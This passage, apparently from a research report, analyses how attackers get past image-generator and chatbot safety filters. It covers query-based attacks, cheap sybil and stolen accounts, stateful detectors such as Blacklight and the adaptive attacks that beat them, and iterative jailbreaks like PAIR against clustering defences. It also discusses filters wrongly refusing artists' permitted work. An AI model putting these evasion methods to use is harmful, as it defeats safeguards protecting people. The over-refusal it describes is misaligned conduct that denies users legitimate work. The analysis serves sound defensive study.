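| Boundary Attack | Whole photo | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | 549 |
| Sign-OPT | Whole photo | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | 219 |
| HopSkipJump | Whole photo | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | 137 |
| HopSkipJump | Any one pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | 256 |
| RayS | Any one pixel | 328 | 244 (74%) | 35 |

The Boundary Attack needed less than half as many queries as OPT but only 23% fewer accounts, because the classifier flagged a much larger share of its queries.

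These numbers are for getting a single altered photo past the classifier. Even RayS, which needs the fewest accounts of the five attacks, would use 35.

### Trading flagged queries for harmless ones

An attacker can trigger fewer flags by approaching the filter's limit more carefully. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about a 100-floor building, in which an egg breaks if it falls from above some unknown floor. Halving the range with each drop finds that floor in about seven drops, but roughly half of them break an egg. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time, which takes about 50 drops on average and breaks one egg. With two eggs, about 20 drops are always enough.

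When an attacker uses queries to measure how far away the filter's limit is, they can choose between a short search with many flags and a long search with few. Attacks also involve many queries that test whether a random change helps. The attacker doesn't have the same choice with these, because nobody can tell in advance which of them the filter will flag.

The number of extra harmless queries needed to avoid flagged ones varied enormously between attacks. One version of RayS needed none. The researchers stopped each measurement once they had enough information, which cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and harmless ones by 8%.

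A cautious version of OPT needed only 686 flagged queries instead of 4,975, but its harmless queries rose about 350-fold, to roughly 1.7 million. At seven flags per account, it would use 98 accounts. The ordinary HopSkipJump attack would use 137 but needs fewer than 2,000 queries in total, so few attackers would choose cautious OPT to save 39 accounts.

### The test on a commercial nudity detector

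The most realistic of these experiments used a commercial nudity detector, which rated each picture from 1 (highly unlikely to contain nudity or adult content) to 5 (highly likely). Debenedetti and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a flag. They ran the ordinary and cautious versions of RayS on 200 pictures, with these typical results for one picture:

| | Ordinary search | Cautious search |
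|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 225 | 311 |
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Harmless queries | 53 | 232 |
| Accounts at seven flags each | 25 | 12 |

The alterations were visible, but a person could still see what the pictures showed.

The cautious search made 86 more queries but got 93 fewer flags, so it uses less of an attacker's budget on any service where a flag uses up about as much as an ordinary query or more.

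The account numbers are calculations, because the detector didn't ban anyone. Every query cost the same, and customers are supposed to submit suspicious pictures. The researchers took the limit of seven violations from Facebook, where at the time the seventh brought a one-day restriction and the tenth a 30-day restriction. An attacker willing to wait out the shorter restrictions might need only 18 accounts for the ordinary search and 8 for the cautious one.

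The calculation also assumes that the service treats each account separately. A service that detected slightly altered versions of the same picture coming from several accounts could close them all much sooner.

### Harmless queries can cost accounts too

With a rate limit, even harmless queries can increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the example of X, which lets an account post 2,400 times a day. They assume that X suspends an account after ten violations, so 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts. But a very cautious attacker might make a million harmless queries to keep the number of flagged ones to 100. Those queries would take about 400 accounts if the attacker switched to a new one whenever the daily limit was reached.

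An attacker could also use fewer accounts and wait longer. Ten accounts sending 2,400 queries a day each would get through a million in about six weeks. That delay may be acceptable to someone who wants one particular picture and has no deadline, but not to someone selling access to others.

Earlier attacks either ignored flags or tried to avoid them regardless of the total cost. Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that weigh the cost of flagged queries against the cost of harmless ones at every step. When a flagged query cost 1,000 times as much as a harmless one, the usual way of finding the filter's limit cost about 2.5 times as much as theirs.

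They also report improvements of up to 40%. In their detailed results, the alterations to the photo were about 40% smaller for the same budget, which doesn't mean that attackers would pay 40% less. When a flagged query cost only two or five times as much as a harmless one, the new method helped only a little.

All these attacks work on pixels, and Salmani and colleagues expect their method to be difficult to adapt to the text prompts of language models. Someone searching for a prompt can avoid flags more simply by testing each candidate on their own computer first, as TYPO did with its local filter.

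### What does a new account cost?

An account that needs only a phone number can cost very little. Many websites text a code to confirm that a real person is signing up, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) describes an index of what these vendors charge for more than 500 sites, and a study in the journal *Science* that examines a year of its prices.

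| Where or what the verification is for | Average price |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |
| X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. This suggests that identity checks raise the price of a fake account, but the effect can't be separated from the cost of the SIM cards. The higher price protects a service only if it requires a local number. If an image generator accepts customers from anywhere, an attacker could use a British or Russian number bought for about ten cents.

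Failed verifications can raise the real price above the advertised one. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time. If the vendors kept the money after each failure, a successful verification advertised at $0.26 would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and less than $0.30 from the second.

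Much of that difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. A service that refused these numbers could make accounts about four times as expensive for some attackers, but it would also turn away honest people who use them.

The supply of accounts is large. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases through June 2026, describes a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. The group earned millions of dollars, which suggests it sold the accounts for at most a few cents each. Microsoft seized the group's websites and other infrastructure, which cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

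A seizure like that raises the price of accounts for many attackers at once, and honest users lose nothing. But DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that openly fraudulent account markets kept expanding between December 2024 and August 2026. It attributes this growth to the big email providers' weak checks on new addresses, which make it easy to open accounts on other services, including AI platforms.

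A paid subscription costs an attacker far more than a text message. In *My Month with Midjourney*, Demsky (2023) describes paying $30 for a month of the image generator Midjourney in late 2022 and making 12,142 pictures, or about four for each cent. An attacker whose account lasts only a few flagged queries gets far fewer pictures for the same $30.

With identity checks, an attacker needs another identity as well as more money for each extra account. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so an attacker who wanted 25 verified accounts would need 25 sets of identity documents, whether borrowed, stolen or forged.

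### From flags to dollars

These prices make it possible to estimate the cost of a search. The number of accounts is the number of flagged queries divided by the number of flags each account can take, rounded up:

$$\text{accounts} = \left\lceil \frac{Q_{\text{flagged}}}{\text{flags allowed per account}} \right\rceil$$

In the following table, a cheap account costs $0.10, a paid account costs $30, and an identity-checked account costs $200. The $30 is what Midjourney charged in 2022, and the $200 is invented. Each account can receive seven flags before it is banned. The search takes 40 queries, which is about the highest average for SneakyPrompt, and half of the 40 are flagged.

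| Search | Flagged queries | Accounts | Cheap | Paid | Identity-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a photo, ordinary | 172 | 25 | $2.50 | $750 | $5,000 |
| Altering a photo, cautious | 79 | 12 | $1.20 | $360 | $2,400 |
| Rewording a prompt, 40 queries | 20 | 3 | $0.30 | $90 | $600 |
| Rewording a prompt, 3 queries | 2 | 1 | $0.10 | $30 | $200 |

A ban is hardly a penalty when accounts are cheap. The 40-query search costs 30 cents in accounts. At OpenAI's listed prices for a square GPT Image 2 picture, the 20 pictures that get through would cost between $0.12 and $4.22, so the attacker might well spend more on pictures than on replacing banned accounts.

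The price of an account also affects how careful an attacker needs to be. Seven flags on a $0.10 account cost about 1.4 cents each, only 2.4 times the price of OpenAI's cheapest picture. At that ratio, Salmani and colleagues' method would help an attacker very little. On a $30 account, each flag costs $4.29, about 700 times the price of that picture, and on the identity-checked account the ratio is nearly 5,000. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed that a flag on Facebook or Twitter costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as a harmless query. Only the identity-checked account falls in that range.

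Caution can waste money on an image generator, because the attacker has to pay for each harmless picture. Suppose refusals are free and each query that isn't refused in the table's two photo-altering searches is charged at OpenAI's prices. The cautious search uses 13 fewer accounts but makes 179 more harmless queries, which would cost about $1 at the lowest price and $38 at the highest. Caution would therefore save money only if an account cost more than about 8 cents at the lowest image price, or about $2.90 at the highest. An attacker with ten-cent accounts and expensive pictures would spend less by accepting the bans.

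### Searches that end before the ban

Bans do almost nothing to stop a search that succeeds within three queries. At most two of the queries can be flagged, so the account survives with five flags to spare. The attacker can run two more such searches on the same account, which spreads the $30 subscription to $10 per search. If flags expire, the account may never reach the limit.

TYPO needed an average of 2.61 queries on GPT-Image-2. An attack prepared entirely on another system may trigger no flags if its first attempt works.

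A service could respond by closing accounts at the first flag. A three-query search with two flags would then use up two accounts and need a third to finish, at a total cost of $0.30, $90 or $600 depending on the type of account. That might deter an attacker who had to pay for subscriptions, but one with the cheapest accounts would still spend only $0.30. The policy would also ban honest users the first time the filter wrongly flagged them.

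Raising the price of an account is therefore more useful against short searches than lowering the number of flags allowed, provided the attacker expects to lose the account. If the attacker keeps the account, its price doesn't matter much, because the attacker pays it only once, just as an honest customer would.

### Coming back after a ban

Reid Southen, an artist who has worked on several major films, lost four Midjourney accounts while testing whether the service would reproduce copyrighted film scenes and characters. He was not trying to make nude or violent pictures. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, 2024) reports that Midjourney banned him without a refund after he published his first results, then banned him again after he opened a second account and published more. He opened two more accounts to complete the project and lost both, along with the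 subscription fees.

He finished the work despite the bans, and he and Marcus found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks. If each account had cost the $30 that Demsky paid a year earlier, the four accounts would have cost $120. That is real money for an individual, but a small amount for someone with a strong reason to continue.

Southen also gave Midjourney a clue that most attackers wouldn't, by publishing what he found. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well the company can recognise a banned person who stays quiet.

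Midjourney later changed its terms to say that users who try to violate copyright or trademarks may face a permanent ban or legal action. Marcus and Southen object that such rules discourage outsiders from testing whether a service is safe. Someone who reports a weakness openly is easier to identify and ban than someone who exploits it in secret, so a service that doesn't exempt researchers may lose the people most likely to report problems.

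### When the account belongs to someone else

Bans have even less effect on an attacker who uses stolen accounts. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using a customer's stolen access key to create sexualised images of celebrities with an AI image generator. Microsoft revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

Microsoft traced the abuse to a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network collected keys that customers had accidentally exposed publicly, then sold access, often in tiers. Microsoft alleges that six people built the tools and that ten others used them to get around the safeguards. The network allegedly created thousands of abusive images, many sexually explicit.

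When an attacker uses a stolen key, the customer it belongs to pays for the pictures, and that customer's account collects the flags. The attacker only has to find or buy the next key. An identity check doesn't help, because the real customer has already passed it.

A strike system could make this worse by punishing the victim. If a company automatically banned any account with seven flags, a business whose key had leaked could lose its access while the thief moved on to another customer's key. Revoking the key is a better response, since the customer can create a new one. But Microsoft's experience in July shows that revoking keys achieves little when others are easy to find.

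Microsoft also tried to deter attackers by suing them. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. A judge authorised the company to seize a website that Microsoft described as central to the scheme (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its amended complaint asks for damages and further court orders, and the company said it was preparing to refer suspects to the police in several countries.

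The seizure disrupted the network, and Microsoft reports that some members began blaming one another and sending tips to its lawyers. Others posted the lawyers' names and personal details online. The company considers this proof that legal action deters attackers, but it hasn't published figures on how much abuse continued afterwards. In its list of cases, Microsoft gives the seizure as the only outcome for Storm-2139, but reports prison sentences of two to three years in another case.

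A lawsuit can harm an attacker much more than a ban, but it is slow and expensive. Microsoft filed suit about five months after the first key was stolen. No company could sue everyone who looks for a way around its filters, so lawsuits make most sense against people who supply tools or access to many others.

### One prompt, many pictures

An attacker who alters photos to get them past a filter must search again for each new photo, so at 25 accounts per photo, 100 photos would use 2,500 accounts. But a prompt that gets past an image generator's filters can produce many pictures, and the attacker can share it with others.

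Suppose a search uses three paid accounts costing $90 in total. If the attacker makes 1,000 pictures with the resulting prompt, the search adds 9 cents to the cost of each. If 100 people each make 100 pictures with it, the search adds less than a cent. So a high cost per search may not protect a service from a well-organised group, even when it would deter a person working alone.

Microsoft found that users of the Storm-2139 network's tools revised their blocked prompts and shared the methods that worked. An anonymous tip to Microsoft's lawyers alleged that a single access point had more than 3,500 users. The tip may have come from a rival with reasons to exaggerate, but if the number were right, a $90 search split among them would cost each user less than 3 cents.

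Sharing a prompt doesn't remove the cost of prompts that fail. If a prompt works with probability $r$, the average number of failures for each success is

$$\frac{1-r}{r}$$

and each failure may add a flag to someone's account. On a $30 account with seven flags, a prompt that works 95% of the time would cost about 23 cents in flags for each successful picture. A prompt that works only 25% of the time would cost nearly $13.

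The lower figure is close to what Wen and colleagues found when they reused prompts on DALL·E 3. If most of those failures counted as flags, each picture from a service like that would be expensive, no matter how many people had shared the cost of the search. But a failed prompt can also produce a harmless picture, in which case the attacker pays only for the picture.

If accounts cost ten cents each, flags would cost an attacker only about 4 cents per picture, even with the less reliable prompt. A filter that catches reused prompts most of the time therefore does little to deter attackers unless accounts are reasonably expensive.

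A company can also force the group to search again by fixing the weakness that a shared prompt relies on. Microsoft says it did this with the methods that Storm-2139's users had shared. After such a fix, even people who have never searched for a prompt themselves have to find a new one or wait until someone else does.

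## Can a service recognise a search from the pattern of its queries?

A strike system counts flagged queries one at a time. Stateful detection keeps a memory of earlier queries (the "state") and looks for repetition across them, even when no single query looks suspicious. Repetition can reveal a search because a program that improves a request step by step usually has to send many nearly identical versions.

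The service first converts each query into a compact form that it can compare quickly, such as a vector (a list of numbers chosen so that similar queries get similar numbers) or a fingerprint (a set of short codes calculated from parts of the query). It then compares the result with those it has stored. If too many stored queries are too similar, it refuses the new query, closes the account or examines the whole group more carefully. The cache of rejected prompts that Villa and colleagues proposed is a very simple version that recognises only exact repeats.

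### A separate memory for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a way to detect attacks on image classifiers from the pattern of an account's queries. They trained a neural network to turn each picture into a vector of 256 numbers, with similar vectors for a picture and its rotated or brightened copies but not for unrelated pictures. For every new query, their system found the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account and averaged the distances. If the average fell below a threshold, the system treated the query as part of an attack, and the service could close the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger it.

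The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries to alter one picture and set off Chen and colleagues' detector 288 times, so an attacker would have used up 288 accounts. Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by disguising the queries. Attacks using their best disguise succeeded 76% of the time but still set off the detector 97 times on average.

With a separate memory for each account, the protection depends on what an account costs. At ten cents each, 97 accounts cost less than $10. The system also can't raise an alarm until an account has sent 50 queries to compare with, so an attacker could finish a 40-query search on one account undetected.

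Closing an account also gives the attacker feedback, because it shows which query triggered detection. Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker could learn roughly 5.6 bits about the detector from each closed account. If the service waited to close the account until the number of queries from it reached the next power of two, the attacker would learn at most 4.4 bits. But the delay could let an attacker send up to twice as many queries from each account.

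### One memory for all accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, designed a detector that ignores accounts. Blacklight first rounds the value of every pixel, which removes very small changes. It then cuts the picture into overlapping strips and runs each strip through a hash function, which turns data into a code that is practically impossible to reverse. A secret value mixed into the calculation stops attackers from working out the codes themselves. Blacklight keeps 50 of the codes as the picture's fingerprint and rejects a query if its picture shares more than 25 codes with any stored fingerprint.

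The stored fingerprints come from all users, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading a search over many accounts.

Li, Shan and colleagues argued for rejecting matching queries instead of banning the accounts that sent them. A ban harms an honest user flagged by mistake more than a rejection does, since the user loses only one query to a rejection, and an attacker with sybil accounts can carry on from another one after a ban. The team also considered sending misleading answers, but this would take more computing power and might let some correct answers through.

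Rejection works only if the detector catches nearly all of an attack's queries, because the attacker can learn from any that get through. Chen and colleagues designed their detector to clear its memory after each alarm because they assumed the attacker would have lost the account. When Li, Shan and colleagues tested it against attackers who kept sending queries after an alarm, it caught fewer than 2% of the queries, and the attacks succeeded 78–100% of the time. Another detector, Blacklight, caught more than 95% of the queries from four of the five attacks it faced. It usually detected an attack within two to seven queries, and none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures triggered it.

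A shared memory creates more opportunities for innocent matches. If two unrelated honest queries match with probability $p$, and the matches are independent, the chance that a new honest query matches at least one of $n$ stored queries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose the chance $p$ that two unrelated queries match is one in a billion. An account with 1,000 stored queries would produce a false match about once in a million queries. But OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week, or about 571 million a day. If the service compared each new query with a full day of everyone's queries, about 44% would match something by chance. A large service would therefore have to define a match much more strictly or require several matches before acting.

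Real queries also aren't independent. Thousands of people may upload the same meme on the same afternoon, and a detector that reacts to a single match would refuse nearly all of those uploads.

### How attackers got past the classifier defences

Blacklight had a perfect record only against attackers who did not take the detector into account. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that detectors of this kind reveal information about themselves whenever they react. Attacks that used this information succeeded almost 100% of the time on several image datasets, up from almost 0%.

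On small pictures, Feng and colleagues' best attack beat Blacklight 99% of the time, with an average of 1,540 queries. The ordinary version of that attack needs about 900 queries without a detector, so Blacklight made the search about 70% longer. On larger pictures, the success rate was 100%, with an average of 10,551 queries. Feng and colleagues estimated that the added queries would cost $1 to $18 at the prices of online services.

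The older detector with a separate memory for each account was even cheaper to beat. Feng and colleagues needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average, depending on the attack, so at ten cents each the accounts would have cost at most $2.10. Chen and colleagues had estimated that an attacker would need 97 accounts. The newer figures are lower largely because newer attacks need far fewer queries.

Feng and colleagues found that tightening Blacklight's similarity threshold helped a little but also caught more honest users. False positives rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of about a million ordinary pictures, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

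### Why better detection brings more false positives

A similarity detector flags a query when its distance from an earlier one is at most some threshold, $\tau$. Its two error rates therefore depend on the same number:

$$\text{false positives} = P(d_{\text{honest}} \le \tau)$$

$$\text{detection} = P(d_{\text{attack}} \le \tau)$$

Here $d_{\text{honest}}$ is the distance between two honest queries, and $d_{\text{attack}}$ is the distance between an attacker's query and the earlier one that it modifies. Raising $\tau$ catches more attacks but also flags more honest users.

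*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves that a limit on false positives also limits detection. A service that tolerates few false positives has to keep $\tau$ small, so its maximum detection rate falls as an attacker spaces queries further apart. Hooda and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested Blacklight and another detector, PIHA, on collections of up to a million pictures.

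Attackers can vary their queries only so much, because queries that are too different stop providing useful information about one another. A detector can therefore make a search longer even when it can't stop it.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives a practical example of the trade-off. The researchers sent Blacklight runs of still pictures from a fixed camera, which look similar because the background barely changes. With its usual settings, Blacklight wrongly flagged all 100 runs in one test and 96 of 100 in another. When the researchers adjusted it to avoid these false alarms, it caught only 53 and 41 of 100 attacks.

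Their own detector also looks for drift in the scores, called soft labels, that an image classifier gives to each possible label. For stills from a camera, these scores go up and down without any particular pattern. During an attack, each query depends on the results of earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift over time. The detector first picks out similar queries and then applies a statistical test for this drift. In the same two tests, it caught every attack and flagged none of the camera runs.

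The results were slightly less clear-cut when Lee and colleagues hid attacks in a stream of ordinary pictures and camera stills. On the larger pictures, 6% of the queries their detector flagged were harmless, compared with 42% of those that Blacklight flagged.

It is less clear whether the new detector can resist attackers who know about it. Lee and colleagues reran two of the adaptive attacks by Feng and colleagues and report that neither beat the similarity check. But their versions also scored 0% against Blacklight on small pictures, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98%, so the rerun attacks were evidently much weaker than the originals. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether an attacker could disguise the drift in the scores.

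### Grouping similar requests to chatbots

People usually prompt image generators with text, which is harder to compare than pictures. Pictures that differ by a few pixels are obviously related, but two prompts can ask for the same thing without sharing a word.

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that compares requests by meaning. An ordinary filter judges each request on its own. This detector also turns each request into a vector and groups it with similar requests from any user. When a group reaches five different requests, a language model reads a sample of them and decides whether together they look like an attack. If they do, the detector blocks the group and every later request that falls into it.

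Similarity alone doesn't condemn anyone in this design. It only decides which requests the second model will read together.

The researchers tried two automated searches on 35 harmful requests. One was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which had defeated safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. The other was PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the text around a forbidden request.

| Search | Success against the ordinary filter | Success with grouping added |
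|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% |

The detector usually identified Boundary Point Jailbreaking within a few queries, although the search was allowed 250,000. Once the detector had blocked a group, every further attempt in that group was also blocked, so the responses gave no more information to guide the search.

Sabolić and colleagues then adapted both searches to the detector. The adapted versions succeeded 97–100% of the time, more often than the original searches had without any grouping. Knowing the detector's exact settings made little difference. An attacker who had to guess which model the detector used to compare requests still succeeded at least 89% of the time. A second detector, which also compared short summaries of the requests, stopped the unadapted Boundary Point Jailbreaking completely but let an adapted version through 94% of the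 time.

These attackers saw only whether each request was allowed or blocked, so an opaque refusal would not have stopped them.

Better tuning raised the success rate of an otherwise ordinary version of PAIR to about 26%. The researchers brought it back to 0% by rewriting the ordinary filter's instructions, which did not increase false positives. A version of PAIR adapted to the grouping still succeeded 87% of the time.

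The experiments counted an attack as successful whenever the defence let a harmful request through, whether or not a chatbot would have given a useful answer. Sabolić and colleagues built the defence from general-purpose language models, and a filter trained specifically for the job might do better. They also did not test a company's live system.

### Getting harmless topics blocked for others

Grouping blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, while the ordinary filter, which judged each request alone, blocked 0.35%. Sabolić and colleagues expect the rate to be higher for real users because they had removed anything borderline from their collection of 560,144 harmless requests.

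An attacker can deliberately make this worse, because when the detector blocks a group, it also blocks honest people whose requests fall into it. With 250 queries, about 0.1% of the traffic, the researchers raised the share of harmless requests that the detector blocked by 5.2 percentage points, or about 50 harmless requests for every query they sent. An attacker who always knew which unblocked group was busiest could have raised it by 9.4 points.

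The attacker can also choose the topic. On an image generator, someone might try to get pictures of a political candidate, a religious festival or a competitor's product blocked for everyone. Banning the attacker's account would not undo this, because the service would still block those pictures.

A service could let such blocks expire after a few hours, but an attacker could then resume the search. It could block only the accounts that contributed to the group, but that would bring back the problem of sybil accounts. Having the second model judge each new request in a blocked group separately would be fairer to honest users, but it would cost more and give the attacker a new verdict each time.

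### Are artists' queries different from an attacker's?

None of these studies used traffic from an image generator. The work on Blacklight and the other picture detectors concerns image classifiers, and Sabolić and colleagues studied text requests. The false-positive rates may therefore be a poor guide to how often a detector would wrongly flag people making pictures.

False-alarm rates measured on classifiers could be much too low for image generators. Someone who sends a picture to a classifier usually wants one label. An illustrator who wants a fox in slightly warmer light may change two words and try again, perhaps dozens of times. Someone editing a photo may upload it repeatedly with different instructions, and Blacklight would reject the second upload. Sabolić and colleagues point out that honest chatbot users often send similar requests too, so their detector uses a second model to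 judge each group of similar requests.

In the worst case, artists' queries would be as close together as an attacker's. The distances $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{attack}}$ would then follow the same distribution, and the detector would flag artists and attackers at the same rate whatever threshold the service chose.

Searches on image generators are also much shorter than the attacks these detectors were designed for. Each detector needs a minimum number of queries before it can react:

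| Detector | Whose queries it remembers | Earliest query it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One account's | 51st |
| Lee and colleagues | Everyone's | 15th |
| Sabolić and colleagues | Everyone's | 5th |
| Blacklight | Everyone's | 2nd |

TYPO's searches on GPT-Image-2 took an average of 2.61 queries, so only a detector as quick as Blacklight could have interrupted the average search. MIND took about 14, just too few for the method by Lee and colleagues to detect. SneakyPrompt's highest average was 40, still too few for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries from the same account.

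Blacklight reacts quickly because a single match is enough, but this rule would also cause the most trouble for artists. Blacklight was designed for images and leaves text to future work. A language model can reword a prompt so thoroughly that its text fingerprints would no longer match, although comparing the prompts by meaning might still connect them.

An image service can also compare the finished pictures. An attacker may describe the same forbidden scene in many different ways, but the pictures should become more alike as the search gets closer to its goal. Comparing pictures would not help with prompts the service refuses before drawing anything. An artist refining one composition would also produce a series of very similar pictures.

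### Adding the verdicts

A mixture of refusals and successes is probably better evidence of a search than similarity between queries alone. An artist adjusting the light in a picture of a fox should rarely be refused, while a program looking for the limit of a filter may be refused about half the time. A service could look for runs of similar queries that keep switching between refusal and success.

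Suppose a service investigates any run of 20 similar prompts with at least two refusals. If the filter wrongly refuses one harmless prompt in 1,000, independently each time, an artist's run of harmless prompts has about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being investigated. An attacker's search with half its queries refused would almost always be investigated.

But a filter's mistakes tend to cluster. The filter might refuse 30% of an artist's variations on a classical nude or a battlefield, even though all of them are allowed. A run of 20 would then meet the condition more than 99% of the time. The rule would work well for people drawing foxes but badly for artists whose work is near the limit. These artists would also have an innocent reason to act like an attacker, because people naturally reword a prompt and try again after a mistaken refusal.

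Sabolić and colleagues used a language model to judge groups. The model could see which requests the filter had blocked, and the sample it read started with those. The researchers did not measure how much this information helped, so their results don't show whether changing verdicts can separate attackers from honest users.

The service could also use its filters' internal scores, even if it hides them from users. In a successful search, the scores might fall gradually from clearly forbidden to just acceptable, much like the drift Lee and colleagues looked for. The fox prompts would score low from the start. But an artist toning down a rejected battlefield scene would produce the same downward drift as an attacker.

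Some searches would produce few refusals, because the attacker has already tested the prompts on a local filter. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a detector like theirs cannot catch transfer attacks.

Given these weaknesses, a suspicious pattern is a better reason for a closer check than for an automatic ban. A service might send the next few queries to a slower, more accurate filter, and most artists would never notice.

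### Storage and delay

Storage is cheap. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who constantly queried at the maximum rate Google allowed would fill 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours, which would cost the service 14 cents a month at 2019 prices. Blacklight needs about 2 gigabytes for a million queries. At that rate, a day of images made with OpenAI's tools would take a little over a terabyte, which is little for a company of that size.

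The comparisons need not cause much delay either. Comparing one full picture with a million others took 23 minutes on the Blacklight team's computer, so the team used fingerprints instead. Blacklight could check a new fingerprint against 100,000 stored ones in a few milliseconds, and the time barely increased as the collection grew. The detector by Lee and colleagues took about 5 milliseconds for each larger picture. A user waiting for a picture would not notice these delays, although neither team tested anything close to 571 million queries a day.

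A detector that asks a language model to read groups of prompts would use more resources. Sabolić and colleagues did not measure the delay or the storage. Their design limits the number of readings, because the model rereads a cleared group only when it has roughly doubled in size. A harmless group that grew to 1,000 requests would need eight readings.

### The privacy cost of remembering

Storing queries for longer makes it harder for an attacker to evade detection by waiting for them to expire. Under the design by Chen and colleagues, an attacker who wanted to avoid every alarm would have to wait for the stored queries to expire 97 times. This would take 97 days if the service stored queries for one day, and more than a year if it stored them for 100 hours.

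Blacklight clears its memory daily. Its designers found that an attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack. A search for a prompt needs far fewer queries, so a 40-query search using the same tactic would take at most 40 days. To prevent this, a service would have to keep a record of its users' requests for weeks or months.

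Those records could be very revealing, because people ask image generators for pictures of their families, illnesses and sexual fantasies, and upload photos of other people who have never used the service. Chen and colleagues warned that keeping queries longer than necessary puts users' privacy at risk, which is one reason their system stores vectors instead of complete pictures.

Blacklight's fingerprints reveal less, because the codes are hard to turn back into a picture. The service also changes the secret value whenever it clears the memory, so it can't match old fingerprints with new ones. Fingerprints protect prompts less well, because anyone who has the secret value could guess a short prompt, calculate its code and check whether someone had sent it.

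A service that compares requests by meaning has to store more. The main detector that Sabolić and colleagues tested stores up to 256 requests per group as ordinary text, and the language model reads up to eight of them at a time. Their second detector is somewhat more private because the judging model sees only summaries, but another model must read every request to write them.

A service with a separate memory for each account can delete a user's history when the account closes. With a shared memory, a deleted request may already have helped to block a group, and that block can continue to affect other people.

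## What do unexplained refusals cost legitimate users?

When a service refuses a harmless prompt without giving a reason, the user has to guess what was wrong with it. They may resend the same prompt or change the wording. These retries can resemble an attacker's search for a prompt that gets past the filter, and each further refusal may count as a strike.

If each guess has a one in three chance of fixing a wrongly refused prompt, the user will collect an average of three flags per prompt, including the original refusal. On a service that closes accounts at the seventh flag, the third such prompt would end the account. If a stated reason raised the chance to four in five, the average would fall to about 1.25 flags, and the account would last until the sixth such prompt.

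Researchers testing AI tools for designing interactive stories asked OpenAI's gpt-image-2 for an "escape from the mental hospital map", and it refused. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) reports that, across the models tested, some refusals disappeared when the researchers tried again, and others only when they added that the content was fictitious.

### How artists cope with refusals

For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to DALL·E 3 for five weeks and recorded their prompts. The model refused 401 of the 2,092 prompts. It returned either a picture or a moderation error, so the artists formed their own theories about the filters. One noticed that the same prompt could pass and then fail. Another decided that the system was checking the finished picture, so a refused prompt was worth trying again. This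 artist asked three times for a painting of Oedipus and the Sphinx in the style of Gustave Moreau and got one on the third attempt.

The artists sent 325 of their prompts more than once, and those prompts made up 1,499 of the attempts. About 56% of all attempts therefore repeated an earlier prompt word for word. Not every repeat followed a refusal, since artists also repeat a prompt to get a different picture. Even so, a detector that looks for similar queries would have found many matches.

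The artists averaged 31 refusals each, which would be enough to close four accounts at seven flags per account. That average doesn't show how often the filters were wrong, because many of the artists wanted to test or break the model and some asked for erotic pictures.

OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited users from circumventing its safeguards, and Taylor and colleagues point out that this ruled out their participants' workarounds. Unexplained refusals make such a rule hard to follow. Users who know that a filter misread a word can replace it in good faith, but without an explanation they can't tell whether a new wording corrects a mistake or evades a rule. They could infer little from the refusals themselves, because the words most associated with them included "banana" and "robot" as well as "fetish" and "corpses".

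"Female" was also on that list, while "male" was among the words most associated with acceptance. This may partly reflect what the artists asked for. But several had already noticed that pictures of women were harder to get, and concluded that the developers considered women's bodies or queer life indecent. A stated reason might have confirmed or corrected this belief. Without one, someone whose body or identity keeps setting off the filter can easily take the refusal as a judgement on them.

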